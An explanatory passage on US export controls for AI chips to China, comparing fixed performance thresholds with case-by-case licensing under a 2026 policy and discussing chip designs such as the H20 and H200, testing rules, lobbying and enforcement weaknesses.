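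### A fixed number or a decision on each case

With a fixed limit, a chip maker can check a design before spending money on it, and every company gets the same answer. But designers also know exactly how much performance to remove to stay under the limit. As chips improve, a fixed limit also begins to cover consumer products. The limit of 4,800 was close to the performance of the best data-centre chip of 2020, but by October 2023 it also covered the RTX 4090, a chip for gamers.

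Officials who decide case by case can consider the buyer, the quantity and the intended use, and they can refuse a chip even if its specifications look acceptable. The 2026 policy uses fixed values to determine which chips qualify and lets officials decide case by case who may have them.

Some of the rule's conditions make custom designs much less useful. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the US when the Bureau published it, and exporters have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China can't exceed half the total the maker has shipped to US customers for use in the US, so a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero. The MI325X has a TPP 1% below the limit of 21,000, but the Bureau seems to have set that limit to fit an existing chip.

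The Bureau also improved how it measures chips. The earlier rules relied on the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Now an independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale has to test samples that it chooses from each shipment. The rules also count any bandwidth between a chip and its memory as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't create a memory connection that falls outside both definitions.

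The policy is less convincing as a limit on China's total computing power. If a maker shipped a million H200s to US customers, the policy would let it send 500,000 to China, which would have as much combined TPP as about 3.3 million H20s. IAPS argues that exports at the permitted scale would dramatically improve China's capabilities, and considers the guidelines tough but the enforcement weak. Laboratory tests done before export can't show who later uses a chip in a Chinese data centre.

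Individual decisions also expose officials to pressure. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* attributes the approval of the H200 to relentless lobbying by Nvidia. The government also has a financial interest in approving sales, because it collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the US for testing. However, Nvidia complains that it can lose sales when licences are slow or temporary, and that new restrictions may apply to a chip by the time it is ready.

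The risk that the government will move the limit costs Nvidia money but helps the regulator somewhat, because a chip maker that expects a change has less reason to design a product right up to the limit. The notification tier of 2023 created a milder form of this uncertainty, since officials could require a licence even for a chip below the main limit. But the tier also had a published lower limit, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under it.
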